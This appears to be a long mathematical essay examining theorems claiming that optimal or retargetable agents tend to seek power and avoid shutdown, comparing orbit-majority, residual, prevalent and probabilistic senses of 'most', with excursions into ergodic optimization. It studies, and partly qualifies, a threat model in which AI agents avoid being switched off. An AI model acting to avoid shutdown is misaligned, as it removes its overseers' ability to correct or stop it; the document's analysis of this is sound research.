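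A small change to the environment removes the problem. Suppose complying leads to a standby state and then to off. We can then swap standby with the crossroads and off with A, which turns the visit distribution of complying into that of carrying on and choosing A. In every orbit, at least as many reward functions now favour carrying on as favour complying, whatever the discount rate.

### Average reward and avoiding shutdown

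Exact matches in timing are rare, and Turner and colleagues describe the required symmetries as hard to satisfy. They therefore also study the limit in which γ tends to 1. In this limit, an agent maximizes its average reward and ignores states it only passes through before settling into a long-run pattern. Its options are then these patterns, each defined by the share of time the agent spends in each state. The simplest pattern is staying in one state for ever, and another is alternating between two states.

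The main theorem compares two sets of these patterns. Suppose the larger set contains a copy of the smaller, and neither involves any state that appears in the remaining patterns that could be uniquely best. Then ending up in the larger set wins or draws in every orbit. A corollary applies this to any single state in which the agent could stay for ever. If there is at least one other such state, ending up somewhere other than the chosen state wins or draws in every orbit. If there are at least two others, it wins outright in some orbits.

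For an ordinary state, the corollary concerns only where the agent settles. A robot that can idle anywhere in a room will tend not to stay forever at the exact centre, but it may well pass through. An agent can't leave a terminal state, however, so to end up elsewhere it must never enter one. This makes the corollary a result about avoiding shutdown.

Turner and colleagues illustrate the theorem with Pac-Man, in a position where a ghost to the player's left is about to end the game. They keep the game's rules but replace its usual score with a reward function that they let vary. Going left leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run patterns. Going left therefore tends not to be optimal, even though hardly any of the reward functions resemble the real score.

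The corollary holds for any terminal state. Of the 24 ways to assign the rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0 to the four terminal states, off has the highest reward in 6 and one of the other three does in 18. The same is true of A, B and C. The count depends only on shutdown being one of four possible endings.

As with other majorities, two of these results can each hold for most distributions without both holding together for most of them. Turner and colleagues give this warning about POWER. In one of their environments, a terminal state has less POWER than a second state for most distributions, and the second has less than a third for most distributions. The distributions for which the first inequality holds need not be the ones for which the second holds, so the theorem doesn't show that most distributions rank all three states in that order.

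### From half to three-quarters

The 2021 theorem guarantees only that at least as many reward functions favour keeping options open as favour the opposite, although the split in the example was three to one. Turner and colleagues asked whether an environment with a million suitable permutations guarantees a stronger tendency than an environment with one. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved that it does in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*.

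They say that L contains n copies of S if there are n permutations of the allowed kind, each of which turns S into a subset of L while leaving the other copies unchanged. With four terminal states, we can swap the off state with A, B or C, so there are three copies. These swaps turn each reward function that strictly favours shutdown into three that favour carrying on. The three are all different because their highest rewards are at A, B and C respectively. So in every orbit, at least three times as many reward functions strictly favour carrying on as strictly favour shutdown.

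In general, n copies guarantee a ratio of at least n to 1. If we count ties as support for both options, the larger set is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit, or three-quarters when n = 3. The guarantee can be slightly weaker than the true ratio because n is a whole number. With three shutdown states and ten other terminal states, the orbit splits 10 to 3 if all the states have different rewards, but only three separate copies of the shutdown states fit among the ten, so the theorem guarantees only 3 to 1.

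The ratio can be enormous in a large environment. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that immediate death might maximize average reward in Pac-Man for only one reward function in a million.

### Retargetable decision rules

Turner and Tadepalli also found that the argument doesn't require an optimal agent. The only fact about the agent used in the proof for the four terminal states was that if it chooses shutdown under some rewards, it chooses differently when the rewards of off and A are swapped. Many agents that aren't optimal also have this property, which they call retargetability.

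Let θ be an adjustable setting of a decision rule, such as the reward function it receives, and let p(X | θ) be the probability that the rule produces an outcome in the set X. The rule is simply retargetable from S to L if there is a single permutation φ such that, for every θ,

p(S | θ) > p(L | θ) implies p(S | φ·θ) < p(L | φ·θ).

If so, L wins or draws in every orbit of settings. For a ratio of n to 1, the rule needs n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ for each orbit, which may differ from one orbit to another. For every setting θ in the orbit that favours S, they must satisfy three conditions:

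1. Each permuted setting φᵢ·θ favours L.
2. Each permuted setting is one that the rule accepts.
3. Different permutations never produce the same setting, even when they start from different settings that favour S.

The second condition matters if some settings are impossible, for example because a designer can only choose positive rewards for certain items.

We can try several rules on the four terminal states with rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0. For each rule, the table shows how many of the 24 permutations of these rewards make carrying on more likely than shutting down, and how many make it less likely.

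| Decision rule | More likely to carry on | Equally likely | More likely to shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the highest reward | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| Choose the lowest reward | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| Choose at random among rewards of at least 2 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Draw two endings at random, keep the better | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Always shut down | 0 | 0 | 24 |

An agent that minimises its reward avoids shutdown exactly as often as one that maximises it. The third rule satisfices, meaning it accepts any outcome that is good enough, and it never favours shutdown here. Only the last rule is not retargetable, because it ignores the rewards and always shuts down. Turner and Tadepalli prove the n-to-1 result for every rule whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes, including rules that choose better outcomes with higher probability but don't always choose the best.

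These rules choose among final outcomes and then carry out whatever plan leads to the chosen one. Choosing an outcome at random is therefore very different from acting at random at every step. Turner and Tadepalli compare the first to driving to a random destination and the second to turning the steering wheel at random.

Permuting rewards among outcomes instead of actions can reverse the result. Turner and Tadepalli consider the opening screen of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which the player has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. If an agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and we permute rewards among the actions, at least four times as many settings favour some action other than "down" as favour "down". Now suppose that every action except "down" would kill the player. If we permute rewards among final outcomes, most reward functions favour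 "down", because survival leads to more outcomes. Both results are claims about what "most" settings favour, and they are compatible because the rewards are permuted among different things.

They also apply the idea to learning. Suppose the reward depends only on which items the agent holds at the end: keys, swords, torches and amulets. The first room contains only a key. If every item has a positive value, an agent that finds the best outcome leaves the room under at least three times as many settings of these values as it stays, because we can swap the value of a key with that of a sword, a torch or an amulet. But DQN, an early deep-learning system for playing Atari games, never picks up even the first key. Changing the values of items it never reaches can't change what it learns, so DQN is not retargetable away from the first room. Go-Explore, a later system that explores far more thoroughly,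 probably is. Turner and Tadepalli therefore speculate that better learning algorithms will tend to be more retargetable.

### Equal weights within an orbit

Orbit majority gives every member of an orbit the same weight. As Turner and colleagues put it in a footnote, "we have endowed each orbit with the counting measure". But a designer doesn't choose among the members at random. Someone who wants a machine to accept shutdown will try to pick one of the six permutations under which shutdown is best, and the existence of 18 others doesn't show that the attempt will fail. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually aim for a good reward function, but reply that it may still be hard to find the members of an orbit that don't reward harmful power-seeking.

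The theorem makes up for some of this by holding in every orbit. Each reward function belongs to exactly one orbit. So where the theorem applies, no kind of reward function that we can define without saying which state gets which reward will usually favour shutdown. This covers, for example, functions that reward only one state and functions with one very large penalty.

The theorem also covers every probability distribution over reward functions, if each is considered together with its permutations. Some distributions are symmetric, meaning that permuting the states leaves them unchanged. This is true, for example, when each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. The orbit of a symmetric distribution has only one member, so the majority claim applies to that distribution itself, and carrying on is at least as likely to be optimal as complying. With four terminal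 states and no ties, carrying on is optimal with probability 3/4 and complying with probability 1/4.

The theorem is weaker for other distributions. Suppose we are 90 per cent sure that an agent gets a reward of 1 for being off and nothing for any other ending, and 10 per cent sure that it gets a reward of 1 for A and nothing for any other ending. Permuting the four terminal states gives 12 distributions. Shutdown has a 90 per cent chance of being optimal in three of them, a 10 per cent chance in another three, and no chance in the other six. Carrying on is therefore more likely to be optimal in nine of the 12, as the theorem requires, but the distribution we actually believe is one of the three that favour shutdown.

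The result is therefore most informative for someone who has no idea which ending gets which reward, even if they know the agent's reward values. With four possible endings, that person should give shutdown at most a one-in-four chance of being strictly the best. Someone who knows more about how the rewards are assigned should use that knowledge, and the theorem doesn't limit how far it can move the probability.

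## Whether "most reward functions" is a claim about residual or prevalent sets

The orbit-majority sense of "most" compares counts of permutations. A mathematician who reads that "most reward functions" favour carrying on might instead take this to mean all of them except a meagre set, or all except a shy set. The claim is false on either reading if at least one reward function makes shutdown strictly optimal.

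### An open set of reward functions favours shutdown

An agent that maximizes its average reward again has four possible terminal states, off, A, B and C. If their rewards are 3, 2, 1 and 0, shutdown is best by a margin of 1, so it remains best if every reward changes by less than 0.5. Shutdown is therefore best for every reward function in a ball around this one. Residual sets and prevalent sets are both dense, so they intersect every ball. The set of reward functions for which carrying on is best does not intersect this ball, so it is neither residual nor prevalent.

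Discounting doesn't affect the argument. The counts in a visit distribution add up to 1/(1 − γ), so changing every reward by at most δ changes the return of any policy by at most δ/(1 − γ). If shutdown beats every alternative by a margin m, it stays strictly optimal as long as each reward changes by less than m(1 − γ)/2. In the first shutdown example, at γ = 0.8, complying had a return of 4 and carrying on 3.84. The margin is 0.16, so shutdown stays optimal if each reward changes by less than 0.016.

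The set of reward functions for which carrying on is best is neither residual nor prevalent, even when it includes nearly all reward functions. With a million other terminal states and independent uniform rewards, shutdown is best with a probability of less than one in a million. But shutdown is still best throughout a small ball around the reward function that gives 1 to off and 0 to everything else.

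It follows that an option is suboptimal for almost every reward function only if it is strictly best under none. Dominated options, such as walking back and forth forever between two rooms, are never strictly best, and they are suboptimal for almost every reward function in both senses of "almost every".

### Why the two notions agree for finitely many states

Policies tie on a very small set. Let f and g be two different visit distributions from the same start, at the same discount rate. Their returns under a reward function r are equal when

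(f₁ − g₁)r₁ + (f₂ − g₂)r₂ + … + (fₙ − gₙ)rₙ = 0.

This equation defines a hyperplane, which is a flat set with one dimension fewer than the whole space, like a line in a plane. A hyperplane is nowhere dense and has zero volume. Turner and colleagues consider only policies that always take the same action in the same state, and a finite process has finitely many of these. All the ties therefore lie in finitely many hyperplanes, whose union is both meagre and null. So almost every reward function, in both senses, has exactly one optimal visit distribution. (It may still have several optimal policies, which differ only in states that the agent never reaches.)

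The agreement extends to every set that we can describe with finitely many linear inequalities.

**Claim.** Let S be a set of reward functions on n states, defined by finitely many linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not". Then S is residual exactly when it is prevalent.

To prove this, we replace each inequality by an equation, which gives a hyperplane. (We can ignore inequalities that are true everywhere or false everywhere.) The hyperplanes divide the rest of the space into finitely many open regions. Within a region, no inequality changes from true to false, so the region lies entirely inside S or entirely outside it. If S contains every region, every point outside S lies on one of the hyperplanes, so S is both residual and prevalent. Otherwise, S misses a whole region, which contains a ball, so S is neither.

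With four terminal states and an agent that maximizes average reward, the hyperplanes are the six sets on which two of the states have equal rewards. They divide the space into 24 regions, one for each strict order of the four rewards. The orbit of the rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0 has one member in each region. Carrying on is better in 18 of the 24 regions, a majority, but it would have to be better in all 24 for the set of reward functions that favor it to be residual or prevalent.

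The conflicts between the two notions in dynamics came from sets defined by infinitely many conditions. In Arnold's circle maps, for example, the open dense set of parameters consists of infinitely many intervals, which leave a set of positive length between them. In a finite decision process, the regions are separated by finitely many hyperplanes, which have zero volume, so the choice between residual and prevalent sets doesn't matter. Neither notion addresses the open question of what share of the space each region should get, though Tarsney's "more likely than not" does.

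### Distributions over reward functions

Turner and colleagues also state results about "most" probability distributions over reward functions. Even with finitely many states, these distributions form an infinite-dimensional space, so the residual and prevalent notions of "most" could disagree there, but they agree on comparisons of POWER.

Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let D* be the distribution that always gives 1 to off and 0 to every other state. Off then has a POWER of 1 and the crossroads has a POWER of 0. Because POWER is an average, mixing D* with any other distribution mixes each state's POWER in the same proportions. In a mixture that is 51 per cent D*, off has a POWER of at least 0.51 and the crossroads has at most 0.49. More generally, POWER changes continuously with the distribution, so off has more POWER than the crossroads for every distribution close enough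 to D*. The distributions that favour the crossroads therefore don't form a residual set. Nor do they form a prevalent set under Anderson and Zame's definition for convex sets, which requires perturbations to work even when they are confined to a small neighbourhood of D*.

The forum post *Categorical-measure-theoretic approach to optimal policies tending to seek power* objects that most readers would take "most distributions" to describe the whole space, not each orbit separately. It proposes defining "most" as high probability under some broad prior over distributions. The post proves that the set of distributions under which one state has more POWER than another is measurable, so it has a probability under any such prior. It then tries two priors but finds neither satisfactory.

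The first prior picks a reward function uniformly at random and treats it as certain. Under this prior, with three terminal states beyond the crossroads, the crossroads has more POWER than off with probability 3/4, as in the calculation with individual reward functions. The second prior is a Dirichlet process, which produces random distributions scattered around the uniform one, with an adjustable parameter that controls how widely they scatter. The probability is again close to 3/4 if they scatter very widely, but close to 1 if they scatter very little, because almost all of them then resemble the uniform distribution, under which the crossroads has a POWER of 3/4 and off has 1/2. The probability therefore depends on a parameter that the decision process doesn't determine.

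### Infinitely many terminal states

The two notions can disagree when there are infinitely many states. Suppose the agent can end up in off or in any of the terminal states 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that it maximizes its average reward, so only the final state matters. A reward function is then a sequence r₀, r₁, r₂, …, where r₀ is the reward for off. Shutdown is strictly best if r₀ is greater than the supremum of the other rewards (the smallest number that none of them exceeds).

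**Probability.** Suppose we draw each reward independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. With N other endings, shutdown is best with probability 1/(N + 1), so with infinitely many the probability is zero. The same holds for any distribution that stays the same when we swap two endings. Each ending then has the same probability p of being strictly best, and since at most one ending can be, these probabilities add up to at most 1. With infinitely many endings, that is possible only if p is zero, so every ending, including shutdown, has probability zero of being strictly best. With uniform rewards, there is almost surely no best ending, because the supremum of the rewards is 1 and no ending reaches it.

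The space of all bounded reward sequences is complete when the distance between two sequences is the supremum of the absolute differences between their terms. The sequence 1, 0, 0, 0, … favours shutdown, and so does every sequence at a distance of less than 1/2 from it. The sequences that favour shutdown therefore contain a ball, so avoiding shutdown is neither generic nor prevalent. This doesn't contradict the calculation with random rewards, because a set can have probability zero under a particular distribution without being shy.

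The result changes if we take the space of all real sequences and count two reward functions as close when their terms, up to some distant position, are nearly equal. This space has a complete metric with that meaning of closeness. For any reward function, raising the reward of a very distant ending above r₀, the reward for shutdown, is a tiny change. The reward functions under which some ending has a higher reward than shutdown are therefore dense. They also form an open set, because each inequality rₙ > r₀ involves only two terms. Avoiding shutdown is therefore generic in this space.

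But it is not prevalent. Shutdown is strictly best whenever r₀ is positive and all other rewards are negative. The shifting argument from Elekes and Nagy's example shows that the set of such reward sequences is not shy.

| Space of reward functions | Standard | Is avoiding shutdown typical? |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many endings, any strictly best for some rewards | Residual or prevalent | No |
| Bounded sequences, uniform distance | Residual or prevalent | No |
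| All sequences, close if early terms are close | Residual | Yes |
| All sequences, close if early terms are close | Prevalent | No |
| Independent uniform rewards | Probability one | Yes |

The uniform distance suits this agent better. If the agent can reach every ending equally easily and the rewards are 1, 0, 0, …, then raising the reward of ending number 1,000,000 to 2 doubles the best available return. A distance that treats this change as tiny leaves out something that matters to the agent.

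The two kinds of closeness give the same answer if the agent discounts and distant endings take longer to reach. Suppose off is one step away, ending n is n + 1 steps away, and the states along the way have reward zero. If the endings' rewards lie between 0 and 1, shutdown is strictly best when r₀ is greater than the supremum of γⁿrₙ. Very distant endings can hardly affect this comparison, so the reward functions for which shutdown is strictly best contain an open set under either kind of closeness. If the rewards are independent and uniform, these functions also have positive probability, about 73 per cent at γ = 0.5.

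Counting permutations doesn't settle the matter when there are infinitely many endings. Suppose we assign the rewards 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to the endings in every possible way. If off gets the reward of 1, we can still swap endings 1 and 2 or leave them alone, swap endings 3 and 4 or leave them alone, and so on. This gives as many arrangements as there are infinite sequences of coin tosses, or real numbers. Equally many arrangements give the reward of 1 to another ending, so each group has "at least as many" arrangements as the other.

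In an infinite orbit, the swap argument for finite orbits still gives each arrangement that favours shutdown its own partner that favours carrying on. But it doesn't rule out also giving each arrangement that favours carrying on its own partner that favours shutdown, just as we can pair each whole number with its own even number although the even numbers are only some of the whole numbers. A few orbits do have unequal counts, such as the orbit of 1, 0, 0, …, which has one member that favours shutdown and infinitely many that don't. Even then, we can't get a probability by giving every member equal weight, because infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to 1.

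### Ergodic optimization

Ergodic optimization has theorems about almost every reward function in an infinite-dimensional space. The field studies the highest long-run average reward available in a dynamical system. There are no actions, because a fixed map moves the state, and the only choice is where to start. The reward is a function on the states, which researchers call a performance function or a potential.

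The doubling map, for example, sends a point x on a circle of circumference 1 to the fractional part of 2x. Let the reward be −cos(2πx), which is highest at 1/2 and lowest at 0. The orbit of a typical starting point visits arcs of equal length equally often, so its average reward is 0. The point 0 is fixed, so its average is −1. The map swaps 1/3 and 2/3, which each have a reward of 1/2, so the average from either point is 1/2.

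No orbit has a long-run average reward higher than 1/2. Let y = cos(2πx), and let m be the long-run average of y. Each step doubles x, which turns y into 2y² − 1 by the double-angle formula. Moving the whole orbit forward one step doesn't change its long-run average, so m = 2 × (average of y²) − 1. The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so m ≥ 2m² − 1, which requires m ≥ −1/2. The average reward is −m, so it is at most 1/2.

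Mathematicians describe an orbit's long-run behaviour with an invariant measure, a probability distribution over states that the map leaves unchanged. It is the counterpart of an agent's visit distribution. A maximizing measure is an invariant measure with the highest possible average reward. In the example, it gives probability 1/2 to each of the points 1/3 and 2/3.

Hunt and Ott (1996), in *Optimal Periodic Orbits of Chaotic Systems Occur at Low Period*, presented numerical evidence that the optimum is typically periodic. They considered smooth rewards that depend on a parameter. The parameter values with a non-periodic optimum typically had measure zero, and the measure of those whose optimum had period p or more fell exponentially as p grew. Because sets of values of a single parameter can be measured by length, these findings describe the share of parameter values with high-period optima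 as well as what happens for almost every value.

Thierry Bousch later proved the first part for the doubling map and the rewards cos(2π(x − t)). According to *On the prevalence of the periodicity of maximizing measures* (Ding, Li and Zhang, 2023), he showed that the optimum is a single periodic orbit for every t outside a set of length zero, and even of dimension zero.

The claim about short periods is less secure. Zoldi and Greenside, in *Comment on "Optimal Periodic Orbits of Chaotic Systems"*, computed the average heat transport along periodic orbits of the Lorenz equations, a simple model of convection. The shortest orbits transported less heat than the chaotic motion, and the highest averages came from longer and longer orbits. However, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Joint typical periodic optimization*, note that Yang, Hunt and Ott later observed short periods becoming typical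 again if the parameters of the Lorenz equations vary along with the reward.

### Ties in infinite dimensions

With finitely many states, the reward functions that produce ties lie in finitely many hyperplanes. *Typical Uniqueness in Ergodic Optimization* (Jenkinson, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for any continuous map of a compact space. The rewards are drawn from a separable Banach space of continuous functions that can approximate every continuous function. The rewards in this space with more than one maximizing measure lie in countably many hypersurfaces, which are like hyperplanes but may bend. A countable union of these hypersurfaces is both meagre and shy, so the set of rewards with a unique optimum is both residual and prevalent.

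Jenkinson and colleagues prove this by treating the highest average as a function of the reward. For a finite decision process, the highest return is the greatest of finitely many linear functions, so its graph consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, and ties occur at the creases. In ergodic optimization there may be infinitely many pieces, but the function is still convex. They show that the maximizing measure is unique exactly where the highest average has a well-defined slope in every direction. They then apply Luděk Zajíček's theorem that a continuous convex function on such a space can lack these slopes only on countably many hypersurfaces.

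Uniqueness doesn't require chaos, and it doesn't imply that the optimum is periodic.

### Almost every reward has a periodic optimum

Contreras (2013) proved the generic version in *Ground States are generically a Periodic Orbit*. For an expanding map, which pushes nearby points apart as the doubling map does, each reward in an open dense set of Lipschitz functions has a single maximizing measure, which belongs to a periodic orbit. A function is Lipschitz if its values at any two points differ by at most a constant times the distance between them. Two rewards are close if their difference is small and has a small Lipschitz constant.

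The proof uses a stretch of an optimal orbit that almost returns to its starting point. For an expanding map, some periodic orbit stays close to this stretch. Subtracting from the reward a small multiple of the distance to the periodic orbit penalizes every other path and makes the periodic orbit optimal. This works if the points of the stretch are far apart compared with the gap between its start and end. Such a stretch exists for a generic Lipschitz reward, because without one the optimal orbit would have positive entropy, a measure of unpredictability, and Ian Morris had already shown that the maximizing measure for a generic Lipschitz reward has zero entropy.

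In these theorems, each periodic orbit is the strict optimum for an open set of rewards, which includes minus the distance to the orbit. The result is that the union of these infinitely many open sets, one for each periodic orbit, is dense. This doesn't imply that a typical reward avoids any particular orbit. Shutdown in a decision process corresponds to only one of these open sets.

The choice of function space affects the result even more than the choice between the two notions. If we allow all continuous rewards and ignore steepness, the generic maximizing measure isn't periodic. As *Ergodic optimization for continuous functions on non-Markov shifts* (2024) recounts, Bousch and Jenkinson proved for expanding circle maps that this measure gives positive probability to every nonempty open set of states. An orbit can follow the best periodic orbit nearly all the time and still visit every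 region occasionally, which lowers its average reward only slightly. A small but steep change to the reward can offset that loss.

For Lipschitz rewards, by contrast, *Ergodic optimization in dynamical systems* (2017) shows that a maximizing measure can cover the whole space only if the reward has the form c + φ(x) − φ(T(x)), where T is the map, c is a constant and φ is a Lipschitz function. The φ terms cancel along an orbit, so every orbit has the same average c. These rewards form a closed subspace, which is both meagre and shy.

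### The prevalent version

Contreras's theorem left open whether a random perturbation also produces a periodic optimum. Bochi and Zhang (2015), in *Ergodic optimization of prevalent super-continuous functions*, proved that it does in a simple system, where the states are infinite sequences of 0s and 1s and the map deletes the first symbol. They call a reward locked if it has a unique maximizing measure, on a periodic orbit, and every reward close enough to it has the same one. Locked rewards form an open set, and prevalent sets are dense, so proving that locked rewards are prevalent also proves that they are generic.

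The proof reduces the problem to a finite one. If the reward depends only on the first n symbols, we can draw a graph with one node for each string of n − 1 symbols and one arrow for each string of n symbols. Each arrow has a reward, and going around a cycle gives the best long-run average. This is a finite decision process without discounting, so the reward functions for which cycles tie lie in finitely many hyperplanes.

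The later symbols also affect the reward slightly, so the best cycle's reward must exceed every other cycle's by more than those symbols can change. This turns each hyperplane of ties into a thin slab of near ties. Bochi and Zhang perturb the reward by a random amount for each finite string and estimate the chance that the result lies in a slab. They bound the number of slabs by 2^(2ⁿ), which is about 4 billion for n = 5, so the slabs must become thin extremely fast for the total chance to tend to zero. The proof therefore requires the influence of later symbols to shrink by a factor of about 2^(−2^(n+2)) from position n to the next, which is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ at n = 5.

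Ding and colleagues weakened this condition but still needed faster decay than Lipschitz rewards provide. In November 2026, Hao, Koval and Li proved the result for Lipschitz rewards in *Prevalence of the periodicity of maximizing measures*. They define the distance between two sequences as θⁿ, where n is the first position where they differ and θ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The influence of later symbols therefore only needs to shrink by a constant factor, such as one half, at each position. The theorem covers any finite set of symbols and any finite list of forbidden strings.

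They don't treat all cycles as equally serious rivals. For example, the orbit that repeats 1020210201 contains the string 1020 twice, so we can cut it into one orbit that repeats 10202 and another that repeats 10201. Their combined total reward is almost the same as the long orbit's. The long orbit can therefore be the best only if both short ones nearly tie with it, which a random perturbation makes unlikely. Other arguments deal with very long orbits and with short ones that don't nearly repeat themselves.

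In *Typicality of periodic optimization over an expanding circle map*, Gao, Shen and Zhang (2025) proved results for smoother rewards on a circle with a real analytic expanding map. Among rewards with r continuous derivatives, those with a periodic optimum contain an open dense set and are Kolmogorov typical for any number of parameters. Rewards with a periodic optimum are also prevalent in any Banach space of analytic rewards that contains all the trigonometric polynomials.

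| Result | System | Rewards | Periodic optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bousch and Jenkinson | Expanding circle maps | Continuous | Generically absent |
| Contreras | Expanding maps | Lipschitz | Open and dense |
| Bochi and Zhang | Sequences of two symbols | Extremely weak dependence on later symbols | Prevalent |
| Gao and colleagues | Analytic expanding circle maps | r continuous derivatives | Open and dense; almost every parameter in a generic family |
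| Gao and colleagues | Analytic expanding circle maps | Banach spaces of analytic functions | Prevalent |
| Hao, Koval and Li | Symbol sequences with finitely many forbidden strings | Lipschitz | Prevalent |

### Systems where the theorem fails

Some chaotic systems have no such theorem. One example is the doubling map on the interval from 0 to 1, with the endpoint 1 sent to 0 so that the map jumps. Hao, Huang and colleagues note that the reward x then has no maximizing measure. The orbit whose binary digits repeat p − 1 ones and a zero has an average reward of (p − 1)/p. These averages approach 1 as p grows, but no orbit has an average of 1. All Lipschitz rewards close enough to x also lack a maximizing measure, so they form an open set of exceptions.

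A claim about typical rewards can fail for many individual systems and still hold for typical pairs of system and reward. Hao, Huang and colleagues consider the maps that multiply x by a number β > 1 and drop the whole-number part. For a dense set of values of β, a periodic optimum is not typical. Yet there is an open dense set of pairs, each consisting of a β and a Lipschitz reward, in which every pair has a unique maximizing measure on a periodic orbit.

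Huang, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Typical periodic optimization for dynamical systems*, found a failure that doesn't depend on a jump. They extended the generic theorem to all sofic shifts, a class of symbol systems that includes those with finitely many forbidden strings. They then constructed a system in which periodic orbits can approximate every invariant measure, but an open set of Lipschitz rewards have a non-periodic optimum. They start from a non-periodic system with only one invariant measure, such as the Morse shift, and insert a new symbol between carefully chosen blocks. The insertions create many periodic orbits, but for some rewards the original non-periodic measure has a higher average reward than all of them, even after small changes to the reward. As with shutdown, this open set of exceptions means that a periodic optimum is neither generic nor prevalent in that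 system.

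## How the distribution over goals changes the verdict

When an agent has finitely many possible final outcomes, residuality and prevalence don't determine how much probability each region of the space of reward functions should get. We can partly settle this by assuming that our distribution over goals is symmetric, so that permuting those outcomes leaves it unchanged.

Drawing a goal from a symmetric distribution is equivalent to drawing a list of values, such as 3, 2, 1 and 0, and then assigning them to the outcomes at random, with every assignment equally likely. Symmetry requires the assignment to be random in this way but doesn't restrict how the list is drawn.

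In the example with four terminal states, the first step doesn't matter as long as the values are all different. The agent can reach any terminal state with certainty, so only the order of the values affects its choice. If its options are gambles, the sizes of the values matter too, and two symmetric distributions can give opposite answers about which option the agent will probably choose.

### Three grades of convergence

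Tarsney considers an agent moving through a finite decision tree of choices and chance events, with at least three possible final outcomes. Each strategy produces a lottery, which is a probability for each outcome. The agent's utility function assigns each outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the agent follows the strategy with the highest expected utility. Only the final outcome counts, so discounting is irrelevant.

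A random agent, in his sense, draws its utility function from a distribution that meets three conditions:

1. It is symmetric.
2. It is regular, meaning that every set of utility functions with positive volume has positive probability.
3. The utility functions that give all outcomes the same value have probability zero, since an agent with such a function would have no goals.

These conditions are meant to express ignorance about the agent's goals. They don't require the utilities of different outcomes to be independent or the distribution to have any particular shape.

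Suppose the random agent chooses between two situations, one of which offers more power under some definition. Power in that sense is weakly convergent if, for every such pair of situations and every distribution that meets the three conditions, the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful situation as the other. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful situation in every such case, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability one in every such case.

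Only the absolute grade amounts to a claim about almost all utility functions. The permitted distributions include the uniform one, which gives each set of utility functions a probability equal to its volume. If an agent drawn from it chooses the more powerful situation with probability one, the exceptions have zero volume. If the tree and the list of outcomes are finite, the exceptions are also meagre, because finitely many linear inequalities define them. Strict convergence can hold even if the agent chooses the more powerful situation with a probability of 51 per cent.

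### Four meanings of "more power"

Tarsney identifies a situation's power with the set of lotteries the agent can get from it, and compares these sets in four ways.

Inclusion, where one situation offers every lottery that the other does and at least one more, gives strict convergence. Suppose an agent with four possible endings can shut down now or carry on, and can still shut down later if it carries on. An agent that likes shutdown best is indifferent between the two and picks at random, while all the others carry on. If there are no ties among the four endings, the probability of carrying on is 3/4 + 1/8 = 7/8.

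Under **interiority**, every lottery in the weaker situation lies in the interior of the stronger situation's set, so an agent in the stronger situation could adjust it slightly in every direction. This gives absolute convergence, because any agent that isn't indifferent among all the outcomes can improve on an interior lottery by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. For example, if one situation makes three outcomes equally likely, and the other lets the agent raise any one of them to 40 per cent and leaves the others at 30 per cent each, every agent that isn't indifferent among all three chooses the second situation.

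Interiority is a demanding condition because a lottery that rules out even one outcome lies on the boundary of the space of lotteries, so it can't be in the interior of any set. If complying always leads to "off", no alternative is more powerful in this sense, and an agent that likes shutdown best never strictly prefers to keep running.

**Permuted inclusion** means that inclusion holds after we permute the outcomes in the weaker situation. It gives only weak convergence. For example, suppose going up leads to outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery for going up into the first lottery for going down, so going down offers more power. But every agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and every agent with the opposite preference goes down. Only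 agents that would have gone down anyway choose the extra lottery.

Under permuted interiority, interiority holds after a permutation. The extra room in every direction leads some agents that would otherwise have been nearly indifferent to converge too, so convergence is strict.

The last two results require a permutation that undoes itself when applied twice, as a swap does, but Tarsney doesn't impose this restriction. The lotteries 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 show why it is needed. Moving each probability one place turns the first into the second, so they offer equal power by permuted inclusion, and a random agent should be equally likely to choose either. But if the agent has one favourite outcome, picked at random, with utility 1, and values the other two at almost 0, the first lottery is better only when the favourite is outcome 1. The agent therefore chooses the second about two-thirds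 of the time. If the agent can also adjust the first lottery very slightly in every direction, that option becomes strictly more powerful by permuted interiority, yet the agent still chooses it only about a third of the time. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing only permutations that undo themselves.

Inclusion and interiority also cover some familiar candidate instrumental goals. An agent that survives can usually do nothing, which gives it roughly the same lottery as being destroyed. An agent that receives free information can ignore it. Survival and free information therefore never shrink the set of lotteries by much, if at all. Money or energy may expand the set in every direction, though Tarsney considers this a big idealization. Real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, and then neither inclusion nor interiority applies.

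### Two options that symmetry cannot rank

Tarsney proves that no broader definition of power can both rank every pair of situations and predict what a random agent will do. The proof uses a pair of options that we can work through with four outcomes.

- **Option A** lets the agent delete one outcome and makes the other three equally likely.
- **Option B** lets the agent choose one outcome to have probability 1/2 and gives each of the others probability 1/6.

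Suppose first that the utilities are 0, 1, 1 and 1. Under option A the agent deletes the bad outcome and gets an expected utility of 1. Under option B it gets at most 5/6, because the bad outcome still has probability 1/6. The other three outcomes are equally good for this agent, so it prefers the option that best protects it from the bad one.

Now suppose that the utilities are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Option A gives the good outcome a probability of 1/3 and option B gives it 1/2. The agent values only that outcome, so it chooses B.

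For other utilities, write them in increasing order as w, x, y and z. The best lottery under option A has expected utility (x + y + z)/3, and the best under option B has z/2 + (w + x + y)/6. The difference is

A − B = [(x − w) − (z − y)]/6.

Option A therefore wins exactly when the gap between the two worst outcomes is larger than the gap between the two best.

This condition depends only on the list of values, not on which outcome gets which value, so all utility functions in an orbit favour the same option. That option is A in some orbits and B in others, so neither is ahead in the orbit-majority sense. Symmetry determines the relative probabilities within an orbit, but the verdict here depends on how likely each orbit is.

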